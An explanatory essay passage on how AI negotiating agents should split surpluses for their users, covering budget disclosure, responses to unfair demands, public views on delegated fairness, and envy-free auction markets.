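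An agent can easily mistake its user's budget for the most the user would willingly pay for a product. Zhu and colleagues gave buyers five different budgets for the same products and found that discounts shrank as budgets grew, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest average discount. Some buyers revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the retail price. A habit of splitting the difference could cause the same kind of loss. Suppose a phone costs the seller 600 dollars and every shop sells it for 1,000. An agent that treats a budget of 1,400 as its limit and splits the difference with the seller's cost pays 1,000. With a budget of 1,000, it would pay 800. Users can avoid this loss by telling their agents what the phone sells for elsewhere instead of how much money they have.

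The agents can also halve things that they value differently, as with the wood and stone. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a test in which two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent gets 2 points per unit of A and 1 per unit of B, and the other gets the reverse. If they halve both goods, each agent gets 150 points. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, each gets 200, which is just as even.

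Accepting unequal results doesn't guarantee that agents avoid waste, either. In the 160 negotiation tasks of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a Claude model came close to the greatest possible joint benefit in 21.2% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. For each model, only about 8% of tasks ended in a deal that was also fair, by a standard that would allow a split of roughly 72 to 28.

### When another agent demands 60%

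An agent that always proposes half still needs a policy for responding to worse proposals. Suppose two agents with different principals always propose an equal split of a 100-dollar surplus. When they bargain with each other, each principal gets 50 dollars. Then each agent meets a third agent that demands 60.

If the demand is final and nobody will ever learn how the agent responded, yielding serves the principal, because 40 dollars is better than nothing. Refusing can pay when the same two agents will meet again. It costs 40 dollars now and, if it makes the opponent settle for half from then on, earns 10 dollars more in each later deal. If p is the chance that it works, refusing pays when

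p × (number of later deals) > 4

With ten later deals, the chance has to be above 40%. With three, refusing loses money even if it is certain to work.

The gain from refusing may also go to another agent's principal. If the first agent's refusal persuades the third agent to ask the second for only half, the second agent's principal gets 50 dollars instead of 40 and the first agent's principal gets nothing. No individual principal would want to give up money for another's benefit, though a developer whose model bargains for millions of people might want every copy to refuse.

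Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, suggests discouraging the demand more cheaply by accepting a 60-40 split with a probability just under 5/6. The other agent then expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50 dollars, so it gains nothing by demanding 60 instead of half. In general, the agent accepts a demand for any amount x above 50 dollars with a probability just below 50/x. This builds on a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one.

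Suppose some opponents always demand 60, while the rest know the agent's policy and choose between demanding 50 and 60 based on it. The principal's average payoff in dollars is then as follows.

| Response to a demand for 60 | 10% stubborn | 40% stubborn | 80% stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Always refuse | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| Accept about five times in six | 48 | 43 | 37 |

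In every column, accepting at random does better than refusing, and it does better than yielding until 60% of opponents are stubborn. But it discourages opponents only if they know about it. If they don't, yielding earns more. A widely used model's policy would be hard to hide, because anyone can test the model thousands of times before bargaining with it.

Readers of Samin's post pointed out that second offers weaken the scheme. An opponent could demand 60 dollars, ask for half if refused, and average about 58. One reply is that the agent could reject every unfair offer before the last and randomize only on that one. Another objection is that the opponent can also commit to demanding 60 whatever the agent's policy is, and has as much reason to do so as the agent has to ignore the opponent's commitment.

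Yudkowsky adds that the agent must consider the opponent's other opportunities, which matter a great deal among machines. If the opponent can try other agents with the same policy, it will meet only 0.2 refusals on average before one accepts its demand for 60. The demand would be unprofitable only if each refusal cost the opponent more than 50 dollars, and approaching another agent usually costs far less.

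A demand for 60 may also reflect an honest disagreement, because the other agent may be counting a cost or an outside option that this one can't see. Randomly refusing some of these demands still loses about a sixth of those deals, but always refusing would lose all of them.

### What people consider appropriate

People might want their agents to divide equally even when it costs them money. Niszczota and Antoniou tested what people consider appropriate when a language model acts for someone. In the first of two experiments, in September 2025, 1,153 people from a representative British sample rated how appropriate each of the eleven whole-pound divisions of 10 pounds was in a dictator game. Half read that a person had chosen the division, and the other half read that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating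 in their group, so the ratings show what people believe others approve of, not just their own taste.

The equal split received the highest average rating in both groups. But people rated eight of the eleven divisions, those giving 0 to 7 pounds, as less appropriate when a model had chosen them. The difference was larger for selfish divisions than for generous ones. Even the equal split scored about 0.2 lower, on a scale from −1 to 1 with steps of two thirds. People seem to object a little to delegating the decision, whatever the model decides.

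In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. They considered it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than one from a person, but more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half if it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou take this as disapproval of models that are unfair to the person they act for. On that reading, people would disapprove of the proposers that gave away most of the sum in earlier experiments, but not of those that offered half. People found a model's rejections about as appropriate as a person's, so they apparently don't mind if an agent refuses a bad deal on someone's behalf.

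These ratings support an equal split as a default, with two reservations. First, one side was always a person, so the ratings may not apply when agents represent both sides. Second, the participants judged other people's agents. Niszczota and Antoniou mention a finding that people approve of self-driving cars that would sacrifice the driver to save more lives, but don't want to own one. People who think agents should divide equally may likewise prefer their own agent to ask for 60%.

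### Fair rules instead of fair agents

If people want tough agents for themselves and fair ones for everyone else, a marketplace could stop relying on agents to be fair. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose auctions for shared resources such as computing power, access to datasets and priority in a queue. Every user would receive the same amount of a special currency for their agents to bid with. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a result fair if it was envy-free, meaning that no one would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

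For the two agents dividing A and B, this could work by giving each agent 100 credits and sharing out each good in proportion to the credits bid for it. If each agent puts all its credits on the good it prefers, each gets 200 points and neither envies the other. Neither has to propose a division or be generous, and neither can demand 60% of the total, because each has only its own credits to spend.

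Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid better. Suppose the first agent guesses that the second will put everything on B. It can bid 1 credit for A, which nobody else wants, and 99 for B. It gets all of A and almost half of B, scoring about 250 points while the second agent scores about 100. The two started with equal money, but the second would rather have the first one's goods. In a larger market, other bidders for A would make this trick less profitable.

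People without agents would have nobody to bid for them, so Tomašev and colleagues expect such a market to need additional arrangements for them. They also note that a fair allocation can reduce the total benefit and that ideas of fairness differ between cultures, so someone would still have to choose which kind of equality the rules should produce. The proposal concerns resources that users share. Someone selling a bicycle has no reason to put it into a common pool, so the buyer's and seller's agents would still have to agree on a price.
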